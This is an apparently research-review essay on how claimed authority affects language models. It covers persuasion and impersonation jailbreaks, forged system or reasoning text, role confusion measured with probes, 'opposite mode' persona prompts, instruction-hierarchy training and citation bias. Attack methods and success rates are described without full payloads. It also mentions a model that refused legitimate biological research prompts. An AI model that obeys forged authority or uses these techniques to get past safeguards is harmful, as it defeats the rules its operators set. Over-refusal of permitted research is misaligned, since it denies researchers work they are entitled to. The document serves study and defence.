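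Across 10.1 million answers, the order increased unsafe choices more than the other five kinds of pressure did, but only from 14.3% without pressure to 16.0%. Omar and colleagues call this harmful obedience and describe it as an inherent feature of models built to cooperate. Yet about nine-tenths of the unsafe choices under orders would have occurred without pressure. In the cases drawn from real discharge notes, even the version without pressure included a request to depart from the patient's recorded plan, so the models may have been following that request regardless of who made it.

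Adding a single sentence that told the model to verify or escalate anything unsafe had a much larger effect than the order. It lowered the rate under orders to 9.6%, well below the neutral rate without the added sentence. Such a sentence may work partly because it gives the model an option besides obeying or refusing.

The psychology news site PsyPost reported a similarly modest effect in conversations between AI agents. A Qwen model changed its position 25% of the time when a low-status agent made an argument, and nearly 31% of the time when a high-status agent made the same one.

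If models simply copied human patterns of influence, other human techniques should also work on them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested one of the best documented, in which a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The requests were for negative opinions about classes of institution, so little was at stake. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

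Of the three models in the 2026 Wharton study, Claude Haiku 4.5 became less compliant and the other two showed no significant change. Jordan did not test authority, but the reversal between model families is a reason not to infer a model's response from human psychology. The type of request also mattered a great deal. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused.

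### Endorsement and misrepresentation in 2024

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, January 2024) presents a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, grouped into 13 strategies. The paper introduced PAP, the persuasive rewording method that Yang and colleagues later compared with DarkCite.

Authority appears in two places in Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy. Authority endorsement, a credibility-based technique, relies on someone else's backing, as the Andrew Ng prompt does. Misrepresentation, which falls under a strategy called deception, includes giving oneself a false identity. In the printed example, the user poses as a forensic scientist who needs harmful text for professional reasons, and GPT-4 supplies it. Strictly, only misrepresentation is a claim about the speaker. The taxonomy classes endorsement as ethical persuasion and misrepresentation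 as unethical, although endorsements can also be made up.

Researchers compared 40 persuasion techniques by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to rewrite 42 harmful requests, three in each of 14 risk categories. They produced 20 versions of every request for each technique and sent all 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5, which had blocked the plain versions. They counted an attempt as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest score on a five-point harm scale. Authority endorsement and logical appeal were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some risk categories. Threats generally did worse.

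The study's better-known figure, a success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covers all 40 techniques and does not measure the effect of authority alone. The researchers ran through the techniques in up to ten rounds, for as many as 400 attempts per request. With up to three rounds, the method failed on every request to two early Claude models.

Rewriting a prompt can also change what it asks for. The forensic scientist's prompt asks for one sample social-media post, and another example asks only for a high-level explanation of a dangerous device. A softer request may succeed because it asks for less, and the comparison between techniques doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the claimed authority.

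### What an unverified claim is worth

Whatever models do now, there remains the question of how much a credential *should* count when nobody can check it. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. Let *H* be a harmless purpose, *M* an intended misuse and *C* the claim:

$$\frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(M \mid C)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid H)}{P(C \mid M)}$$

When a user claims to be an expert or official, the odds that their purpose is harmless equal the odds before the claim multiplied by the probability that a harmless user would make the claim, divided by the probability that a misuser would.

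Suppose 1,000 people ask for the storeroom code, of whom 950 have a proper use for it and 50 intend to steal. The odds start at 19 to 1. Suppose also that 40% of the honest group, or 380 people, say they work in facilities. The value of that statement then depends entirely on how many thieves make it:

| Thieves who make the claim | Honest claimants | Thieves among claimants | Share of claimants who are honest |
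|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 380 | 10 | 97.4% |
| 40% | 380 | 20 | 95.0% |
| 80% | 380 | 40 | 90.5% |

In the middle row both groups make the claim equally often, so it doesn't help the assistant tell them apart. In the last row thieves make the claim more often because they have more need of an excuse, so it counts against the person making it. Relying on the claim can also make it less informative, because anyone can type it. If the assistant gave the code to everyone who mentioned facilities, thieves would soon learn to mention it. A staff login is hard to copy, and if 40% of the honest group but only 1% of the thieves could pass it, the honest share among those who passed would rise to 99.9%.

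The usual argument against refusing people who state a profession is that most of them are telling the truth and that refusing them does harm. A nurse who gets no answer about a dose may make a worse decision, and a security researcher may fail to fix a flaw. Being strict about false credentials also affects people with real ones. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly every biological research prompt, even when the user had a legitimate research context. It would be hard to fool by claiming to work at a laboratory, but it would also be of little use to researchers who do.

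The arithmetic partly supports this reply. At 95% the honest share is high before anyone claims anything, so answering can be right even if the claim is worthless. Let *B* be the benefit of answering an honest person and *L* the loss from answering a misuser. Answering does more good than harm when

$$\frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(M \mid C)} > \frac{L}{B}$$

If the user makes no claim, the assistant should answer when the harm from a theft is less than 19 times the benefit of answering an honest user. In the first row of the table, the claim doubles the odds that the user is honest to 38 to 1. It therefore changes the decision only when the ratio of harm to benefit is between 19 and 38. Below that range the assistant should answer everyone, and above it the assistant should refuse even people who claim a credential. For most questions about medicines or household chemicals, the ratio is low. For help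 with a weapon that could kill thousands, it is so high that no typed credential could be enough, even though most of the people asking may be honest.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic takes a similar approach in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude may give more latitude on medication doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people pose as doctors to get past safeguards. A business that builds a product on Claude can also tell it to trust users' claims about their occupation, which makes sense if, for example,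 the business has already checked that they are clinicians.

Anthropic is stricter about claims to speak for Anthropic. Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to the company and should be suspicious of unverified messages that say otherwise. This is because Anthropic's staff can change Claude's training or standing instructions, so they rarely need to identify themselves in a chat, while an impostor stands to gain from claiming to be one of them. Claude can be less wary of a message that asks it to be more careful, since obeying it would do little damage even if it were fake.

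OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ties a message's authority to the channel through which it arrives. Under the December 2025 version, models should not let commands, moral appeals or clever arguments in a lower-ranking message change how they interpret a higher-ranking rule. A user who claims to work for OpenAI still has only a user's authority, even if the claim is true. An impostor who wants more authority has to make the message look as if it came through a higher-ranking channel.

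## Imitating system text or naming another model as the speaker

A user who types a fake company notice relies on the model to mistake where the text came from. The model can make this mistake because software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any web page into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and labels each part with its role. The usual roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool, where tool text is whatever a search engine, a file or another program returns. Models that reason before answering also have a role for their own reasoning.

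Forging a speaker label takes more than typing its text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that the software separates messages with special tokens, which it never creates from text supplied by a user or web page. If a user types the same characters, the software turns them into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify every speaker by finding the most recent special token and reading the label after it, a task simple enough for a two-layer network.

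### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which settles conflicts between roles. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. They define the rule as a set of acceptable replies that shrinks with each role. It starts as *B*₀, all possible replies. If role *i* accepts only the replies in *C*ᵢ, then

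$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if that leaves at least one reply} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the storeroom example, the system message might limit replies to those without the code, and the developer's message might limit them to English. A user's request for a short answer would narrow the allowed replies further. If the user asks for the code, no reply can satisfy all three messages, so the model should ignore that request.

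A label doesn't always show whether text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a product will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the question is only information to report. If the user has told the assistant to answer new mail, the same question calls for an action, which a system rule about confidentiality may forbid.

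OpenAI's order of authority doesn't include the model's own reasoning, but the model has learned to trust that reasoning and act on its conclusions. Text that passes for the model's reasoning looks like a decision the model has already made about how the safety rules apply, so it doesn't have to outrank them.

### Role confusion and role probes

When a model obeys a forged notice, its answer doesn't show whether it mistook the notice for a real system message or recognised it as user text and obeyed anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue for the first explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They call it role confusion, in which untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

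To measure which role a model represents each token as having, researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained the probe to predict the label from the activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only differences caused by the label. For each token of a new text, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as belonging to each role.

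The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and changed only the labels. These were the average probabilities for the passages that the model had originally written as reasoning:

| Labels on the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

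The probes gave the text with the false user label only a 2% probability of being user text. In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four models, when user-written text carried a tool label, the probes still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text.

Style can outweigh the label because the two almost always agree in training. For example, short requests usually come from users, and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent label and style as a single signal, to which style contributes more. Edelman and colleagues add that a model can infer roles correctly from style in nearly all its training conversations, so training does little to teach it the more reliable method of reading the label.

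In Ye and colleagues' tests, text also scored as less system-like on the probes the later it appeared, and adding system labels made no difference. This could explain why long system prompts lose some of their effect.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on six models that almost never answered the same harmful requests without it. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to over 80% across models. Probe scores, which measure how strongly a model represents the forged text as reasoning, predicted which attempts would work. When 626 attempts were grouped by score, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%. In a separate test, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using a command hidden in a web page. Success rose from 2% in the group where the probes scored the command as least like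 user text to 70% in the group where they scored it as most like user text. The probes score the text before the model writes anything, so the scores can't be a by-product of a harmful answer.

Other measurements are less clear. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to newer Qwen and Gemma models and treated resemblance to system text as a sign of attack. Its scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This test was exploratory and used user messages rather than the web pages used in the earlier experiment.

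Models also represent more than surface style. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) separately varied whether a sentence served as an instruction or as data and whether it appeared in quotation marks. A probe trained on one pairing of function and format still scored about 0.92 when the pairing was reversed, while a classifier using only surface cues scored 0.51. This counts against the idea that models go by style alone, but it doesn't show that they read role labels correctly, because the surrounding request indicated each sentence's function.

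Edelman and colleagues found that newer commercial models use a mixture of cues to identify a message's role. They showed a model a conversation, picked a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content, with text typical of one role placed in a message from another. Others had neutral content but included false boundaries within the message. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on false boundaries, while GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content than on false boundaries.

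Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model tested. On AgentDojo, the researchers compared how often a model carried out an instruction from the real user with how often it carried out the same instruction hidden in tool output. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's instruction 28.6% of the time and the hidden one 29.7% of the time, so the forgery had about as much authority as a real user message. Across six models, the rate for hidden instructions was between 63% and 104% of the rate for the user's. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into the tool output, which a careful product would filter, so these figures describe the models and not finished products. The figures also cover only agent hijacking, and a model that accepts a forged user message may still refuse a dangerous request, just as it would refuse one from the real user.

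### Failures after the role is clear

Role confusion can't account for every violation. Kariyappa and Suh divide compliance with the hierarchy into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which has priority, and writing a reply that follows the decision. They gave three reasoning models conflicting instructions and used the models' written reasoning, an imperfect record of what a model computes, to find the step where each failure began. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke safety rules, it had usually got the priority wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reached the right decision and then failed to follow it. In one case, a model noted that its reply must not contain a secret access code, then revealed the code while describing its instructions.

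The problem got worse as more conversation separated the system prompt from the conflicting user message. In a harmless test on Gemma 4 31B, the system prompt required English and a later user message asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when asked directly, it could identify both the conflict and the faulty reply almost perfectly. Kariyappa and Suh used this ability as a defence by having models check the conversation for conflicts or review their drafts. On GPT-5.3, checking reduced violations by 86% under fixed attacks but by only 45% when the attacker adapted to the defence.

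*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar gap in smaller models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack from the early layers, but changing the activations before layer 19 had almost no effect on compliance. Detecting an attack and deciding to comply therefore seem to be separate steps, though detecting an attack is not the same as identifying who wrote it.

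### The model claim

A user who names another model as the speaker doesn't need forged labels, because they are writing openly as a user. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three patterns. In "superior mode", the assistant simulates a version of itself with extra privileges. In "opposite mode", it simulates a version that does whatever it would normally refuse to do. An "alternate model" is a separate fictional AI whose behaviour the user defines.

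Appeals to the "original" model suggest that an unrestricted speaker still exists beneath the safety training. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues instead that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". A base model, the version before safety training, can continue text in the voice of many characters, and none of them is its real self. An assistant that claims to relay the original model's answer is therefore writing both the introduction and the answer itself.

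Imitating system text makes the user's words look as if they came from a higher-ranking source, while naming another model as the speaker makes that model seem responsible for the output. A model that could perfectly identify who wrote each part of its input would detect a forged company notice. This ability wouldn't stop the second technique, because the claim about who is speaking really does come from the user. Ranking instructions by their source helps there only if a higher-ranking rule applies the limits to whichever character is speaking.

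There is little evidence on why naming another model as the speaker works. Yu and colleagues tested 448 jailbreak prompts from online sources on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Prompts that simulated another AI succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 24% for other role play. But the prompts simulating another AI were also longer on average, and longer prompts tended to succeed more often, so length alone may explain the small difference.

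The researchers then altered their most successful prompt one part at a time. Renaming the fictional AI changed little. Removing either the statements that it had no ethics or the statements that it never refused cut the success rate by almost half. On this evidence, the speaker's described behavior matters more than its name. But the researchers tested only one prompt, and only with requests for misinformation. Every version also kept the second speaker, so the test doesn't show what would have happened if the same instructions had addressed the assistant directly.

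Work on personas, the characters that a model can adopt, suggests a possible mechanism. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models playing up to 275 characters and subtracted the average from the activations of the ordinary assistant. The resulting direction measures how close a model is to its usual character. Persona prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%, and pushing the activations back towards the assistant reduced that rate.

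For two of the models, they also set a minimum value *τ* along this direction *v*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises the activation *h* to the minimum *τ* if it falls short and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on four tests of ability. The intervention shows that moving away from the assistant contributes to the harm, but distance doesn't fully explain it, since a demon persona produced more harmful answers than an angel persona about equally far from the assistant.

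*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) links successful persona prompts to an "evil persona" direction that failed direct requests don't activate. The models had been fine-tuned to have that character. The measurements also come from the replies, so a harmful reply might activate the direction because of its content, regardless of what caused the reply.

It is still conjecture that these findings apply to prompts that name another model as the speaker, because the persona prompts that Lu and colleagues print use human characters, such as an extremist or an author, not a rival AI. It is also conjecture that an assistant complies because someone else seems responsible. A direct test would keep the request and all permissions the same and change only whether the assistant, another AI or a human character gives the answer. None of these studies made that comparison.

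### Training on the hierarchy

Training can make models follow the hierarchy more reliably. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks in which a high-ranking role set a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote low-ranking messages to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, and revised them after seeing which ones worked. A short program checked each answer instead of an LLM judge. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

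Average performance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The trained model also did better against fake system messages, a kind of attack the researchers had kept out of training. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This result is the most relevant to jailbreaks because it shows that better handling of roles can also protect safety rules.

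The strongest test used 127 paid people who could revise their attacks after each failure. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. Adding a monitor that checked the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%. However, an attacking model trained specifically against the defence succeeded more and more often. The model's quality also fell somewhat. Its win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 dropped from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score declined.

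Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that earlier training sets, including OpenAI's, contained conflicts over constraints, such as the format of an answer, but none between two complete tasks. They created 9,544 examples in which each of two instructions asks the model to process the other. The system message might ask the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user asks it to swap the upper and lower case letters in the system message. The correct reply wraps the user's message in tags without carrying it out, so the model practises treating a lower-ranking instruction as text.

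They scored models by dividing performance under conflict by performance without it. Training on these examples raised the score by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, on tasks quite unlike the training examples. Performance without conflicts changed little on average. But the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models, and Guo and colleagues' defence began to weaken against adaptive attackers.

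Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny model in stages that mimic the training of a chat model. After ordinary chat training, it identified roles by content and ignored false boundaries. Training against misleading content fixed that weakness, but the model then began to rely on boundaries without distinguishing real ones from imitations. The result partly held for a full-size model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training it against false boundaries gave no protection from misleading content, and training it against misleading content helped only slightly with false boundaries. Better results on familiar attacks may therefore mean that a model relies on a different cue, not that it has learned to identify roles from the real labels.

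### Marking provenance inside the model

Another approach is to supply each token's origin in a form that nobody can type. ASIDE, an earlier method, rotates the numerical representation of untrusted tokens. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, instead change attention, the process by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. The surrounding software assigns each token to a channel, such as trusted or untrusted, and each head learns how much weight to give each channel. If *sⱼ* is a head's usual score for token *j* and *σ(gⱼ)* is the learned gate for its channel, between 0 and 1, the new weight is

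$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{\sigma(g_j)\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_k)\,e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose an attention head attends to only two tokens, one from the user and one from a web page, and scores them equally. Gates of 1 for the user token and 0.1 for the web page token change their shares of attention from 50% each to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend to the page normally, so the model can still summarise it.

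The gates cut the best success rate of an attacking model trained to find successful injections against gpt-oss-20b from 97% to 10%. With SecAlign, a defence based on fine-tuning, the attacker's best rate was 85%. Role probes also recognised tool output more accurately with the gates in place, and hidden commands looked less like user text. But an attacker with full access to the model could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computing power. On one agent benchmark, Llama 3.3-70B completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks with the gates, down from 33.7%. ASIDE did worse, because gpt-oss-20b largely lost the ability to use tools under it.

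A more basic limit for jailbreaks is that system and user text usually share the trusted channel, so the gates can't distinguish a real company notice from one the user typed. Developers could give user text its own channel, but Shilov and colleagues tested the method against commands in outside content. They also point out that the gates only enforce a boundary, and someone else has to decide which sources to trust.

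Role probes can use the true role labels without changing the model. The software has a record of each message's role, so it can raise an alarm when a probe shows that the model represents part of a tool result as user text. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, so that the probes couldn't infer roles from content. The probes separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, including kinds of forgery they had not seen in training. They can't detect attacks that don't forge a role, including most of those that name another model as the speaker.

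Whether any such method could be perfect is a theoretical question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can't be if trusted and untrusted text pass through the same representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

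where TV is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

The result depends on the overlap, which is certain at the start because a word has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap continues in later layers, where the model has combined each word with its context. Edelman and colleagues describe a two-layer method that shows a network can recover roles from genuine markers, so the assumption may hold for today's models but not for every possible one. The argument also does not apply to systems in which separate software makes the sensitive decisions, such as a staff login that controls access to the storeroom code.

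## How attributed answers affect readers and automated judges

Suppose the storeroom assistant accepts a source claim and replies, "According to the staff handbook, the code is 4821." The visitor who made up the handbook entry knows the attribution is false, but a colleague who receives the reply in a forwarded message sees only a number attributed to a trusted document. Any software that later stores, ranks or grades the text has the same limited information. The damage depends on how accurate the content is and how much the false attribution leads readers to believe it. Researchers have studied both almost entirely with ordinary questions, so applying their results to jailbroken answers is an inference.

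### Accuracy when the prompt contains a citation

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built the AuthorityBench benchmark to measure how citations in a prompt affect a model's accuracy. They combined 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations. This gave 220,564 prompts, about 55,000 for each of the four combinations. They also tested the models on every claim without a citation. An LLM judge, given the correct answers, labelled each output as a hallucination or not. When the claim was true, the researchers interpreted a hallucination as the model denying it.

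| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation | Published rise (points) | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 3.8 | Rose |
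| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

(For Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the published rise differs slightly from the gap between the two rates, apparently because it uses a baseline from the full set of prompts.)

Fabricated citations raised errors on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. But a model that deferred to a citation would be more likely to accept the claim that came with it, so deference should reduce errors on true claims.

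The results for false claims suggest a different explanation for some of the models. Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude. The citations seem to have made these three models more likely to reject any claim, true or false, rather than to defer to the citations. That would explain why they denied more true claims and accepted fewer false ones. The Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim, which neither deference nor a tendency to reject claims can explain alone.

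There was some reason to doubt the citations. In every condition, half of them came from a different field than the claim, and a "real" citation had to exist but not necessarily support the claim. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from another field. Real citations increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, but because so many citations were mismatched, this doesn't show that a relevant, genuine source would do the same.

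Khurana and colleagues also write that a true claim with a fabricated citation was the worst condition for every model, but their own rates contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B misjudged 42.2% of false claims without a citation, and DeepSeek misjudged 19.4%. Both figures are higher than the corresponding ones in the table.

The prestige of the cited venue hardly mattered. The researchers sorted venues into four tiers, and each model's error rate varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across them, with no consistent trend. Other studies found a gradient when they varied authority more widely. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying expertise, and the models followed the hints more as the apparent expertise increased. Kumar and Chopra found a similar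 pattern when they moved from hedged wording to a "verified source". A model may treat a minor journal and a famous one alike because both indicate an academic source.

A source claim puts a fabricated citation into the prompt, so AuthorityBench gives reason to doubt that the resulting content is even as accurate as the model's ordinary answers. This evidence is indirect, because the models in AuthorityBench assessed claims that someone else had written, while a source claim asks the model to write the content itself. An invented document also adds no evidence for the content, even if it names a prestigious journal.

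### Human readers

Readers may still treat the attribution as evidence. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choice, read GPT-4's answers (cut to at most three sentences), and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw the top results of a web search for the answer's text, and others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. The software added all links after GPT-4 had answered, so even the relevant ones were not its sources.

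Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. The increase over no citations was modest, less than a fifth of the typical spread in ratings, partly because people already trusted the answers without citations.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their model, which adjusts for demographic differences, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust and random ones added 0.12 (0.39 − 0.27). The 0.12-point gain is small enough to be chance, so the claim looks weak on these figures alone.

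Citation checking probably doesn't explain the whole 0.27-point difference between answers with random citations and answers with relevant ones. Citations appeared only as numerals in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over one to see its web address. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. They checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For those checks to explain the whole difference, the checked random answers would have to score nearly three points lower than the rest. They averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations.

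Much of the difference between random and relevant citations therefore probably came from which people were in each group. The analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are, and this also affects the main result. Still, for nine answers in ten, random and relevant citations looked the same to the reader, so any trust the numerals added didn't depend on what they linked to.

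Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. When those citations were random, the ratings were no higher than for answers with no citations. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Participants who checked a random citation didn't rate later answers significantly lower, so finding one irrelevant citation apparently didn't make them wary of the chatbot in general.

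Other studies suggest that people rarely use citations to check answers. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making participants feel that they needed to check them. When participants did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot. Interface design may contribute to this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concluded that many interfaces present references as static decoration and do little to support active checking.

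*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which people who verified sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still sometimes relied on it too much.

### From ordinary answers to jailbroken ones

Some of these results may apply more strongly to jailbroken answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. Readers largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. Many payloads are technical instructions, where attribution matters most. A fabricated reference also fits its subject, unlike a random link, so a reader has to look for the document to discover that it's fake.

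Other differences could weaken the effect. Someone who invented the citation in a prompt has less reason to trust it than a later reader does. People may also be more careful with dangerous instructions than with a question about the distance to the Moon, though they may want the answer so much that they check it less. Researchers could test this safely by giving people false but harmless instructions, such as a wrong code for a practice lock, with and without a reference to an invented manual, and recording how many people try them.

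### Answers that other systems store and retrieve

An attributed answer can also reach people through another model. An assistant may save a false statement in its notes, and it may come back later as a retrieved record. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied a simplified version of this problem with Claude Opus 5. The model had to give a named item's colour code or abstain, with no reliable information about the code.

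The model never adopted a false code stated in an earlier assistant message in 46 scored trials. It adopted a false code from a retrieved record in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Adding notes to the record saying that nobody had checked it did not reduce adoption, which occurred in 15 of 24 trials. The notes may have done harm, because when the recorded code was correct, the model gave it in only 3 of 12 trials with the notes, compared with 11 of 12 without them.

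A further test shows that ordinary text can also lead the model to adopt a false code if the text is presented as a record to consult. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in the retrieved format and the other in ordinary text. The model adopted the false code in 60 of 60 trials when the ordinary text contained it and in 57 of 60 when the retrieved record did. In a separate run, where the model could check the code with a reliable tool, it did so every time and never gave a false code.

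Retrieval-augmented generation forces a model to choose when the retrieved documents conflict with the user. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, took reading-comprehension questions and made pairs of passages that were similar except for the answer. They put one passage in the user's message and presented the other as a result from a database. Their measure of authority bias compares error rates:

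$$B = \left| R_{\text{user wrong}} - R_{\text{database wrong}} \right|$$

*R* is the share of questions that a model answers incorrectly when the named side supplies the false passage. All six models made more errors when the user supplied it. For GPT-3.5, *R* was 11.6% for the user and 5.4% for the other side. The rates were 19.8% and 2.5% for Mistral, and 32.8% and 9.7% for Vicuna. These are old models, but Llama 3-8B showed the same pattern, at 21.5% and 6.1%.

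Li and colleagues attribute this to the user's authority as a human, but in their prompt the user asks the model to read the user's paragraphs and answer a question. A model that follows this request will favour the user's passage regardless of who seems more authoritative. The order of the passages also mattered more than the researchers acknowledge. When the user's passage came first, Vicuna's gap shrank from 23.1 points to 1.5, though the other models still had clear gaps.

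When told which passage came from the user and which from the database, the models identified the more credible one between 49% and 59% of the time, close to guessing. Given only the correct passage, they answered about 88% to 94% of questions correctly. The researchers therefore added a separate fact-checking stage that finds contradictory sentences, searches the web for evidence and tells the model which side is more reliable. On Llama 3-8B, this cut the gap from 15.4 points to 5.3. It took about 4.3 seconds per question, while asking the model to reason step by step took 0.4 seconds but did not reliably reduce errors.

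A label alone can also change which document a model cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that models more often attributed their answers to documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written them. A generated text with a false human author could therefore be cited more often.

### Recommending papers

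The effects of content and authority are easier to separate in paper recommendation. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose the best of ten papers for each of 250 computer-science queries. They kept the titles and abstracts the same and changed only signs of prestige, such as the venue, citation counts and authors' records. In one condition they swapped these details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, and in another they gave middle-ranking papers elite details.

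The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations, with rates from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1-8B. Some of those changes may be chance, because the models ran with their default randomness settings and could have chosen differently on an identical prompt. The share of recommendations that went to prestigious papers is a better sign of bias. Papers that originally had high prestige made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations, but only 32.5% after the swap. Most of their advantage therefore came from their prestige, not their titles or abstracts.

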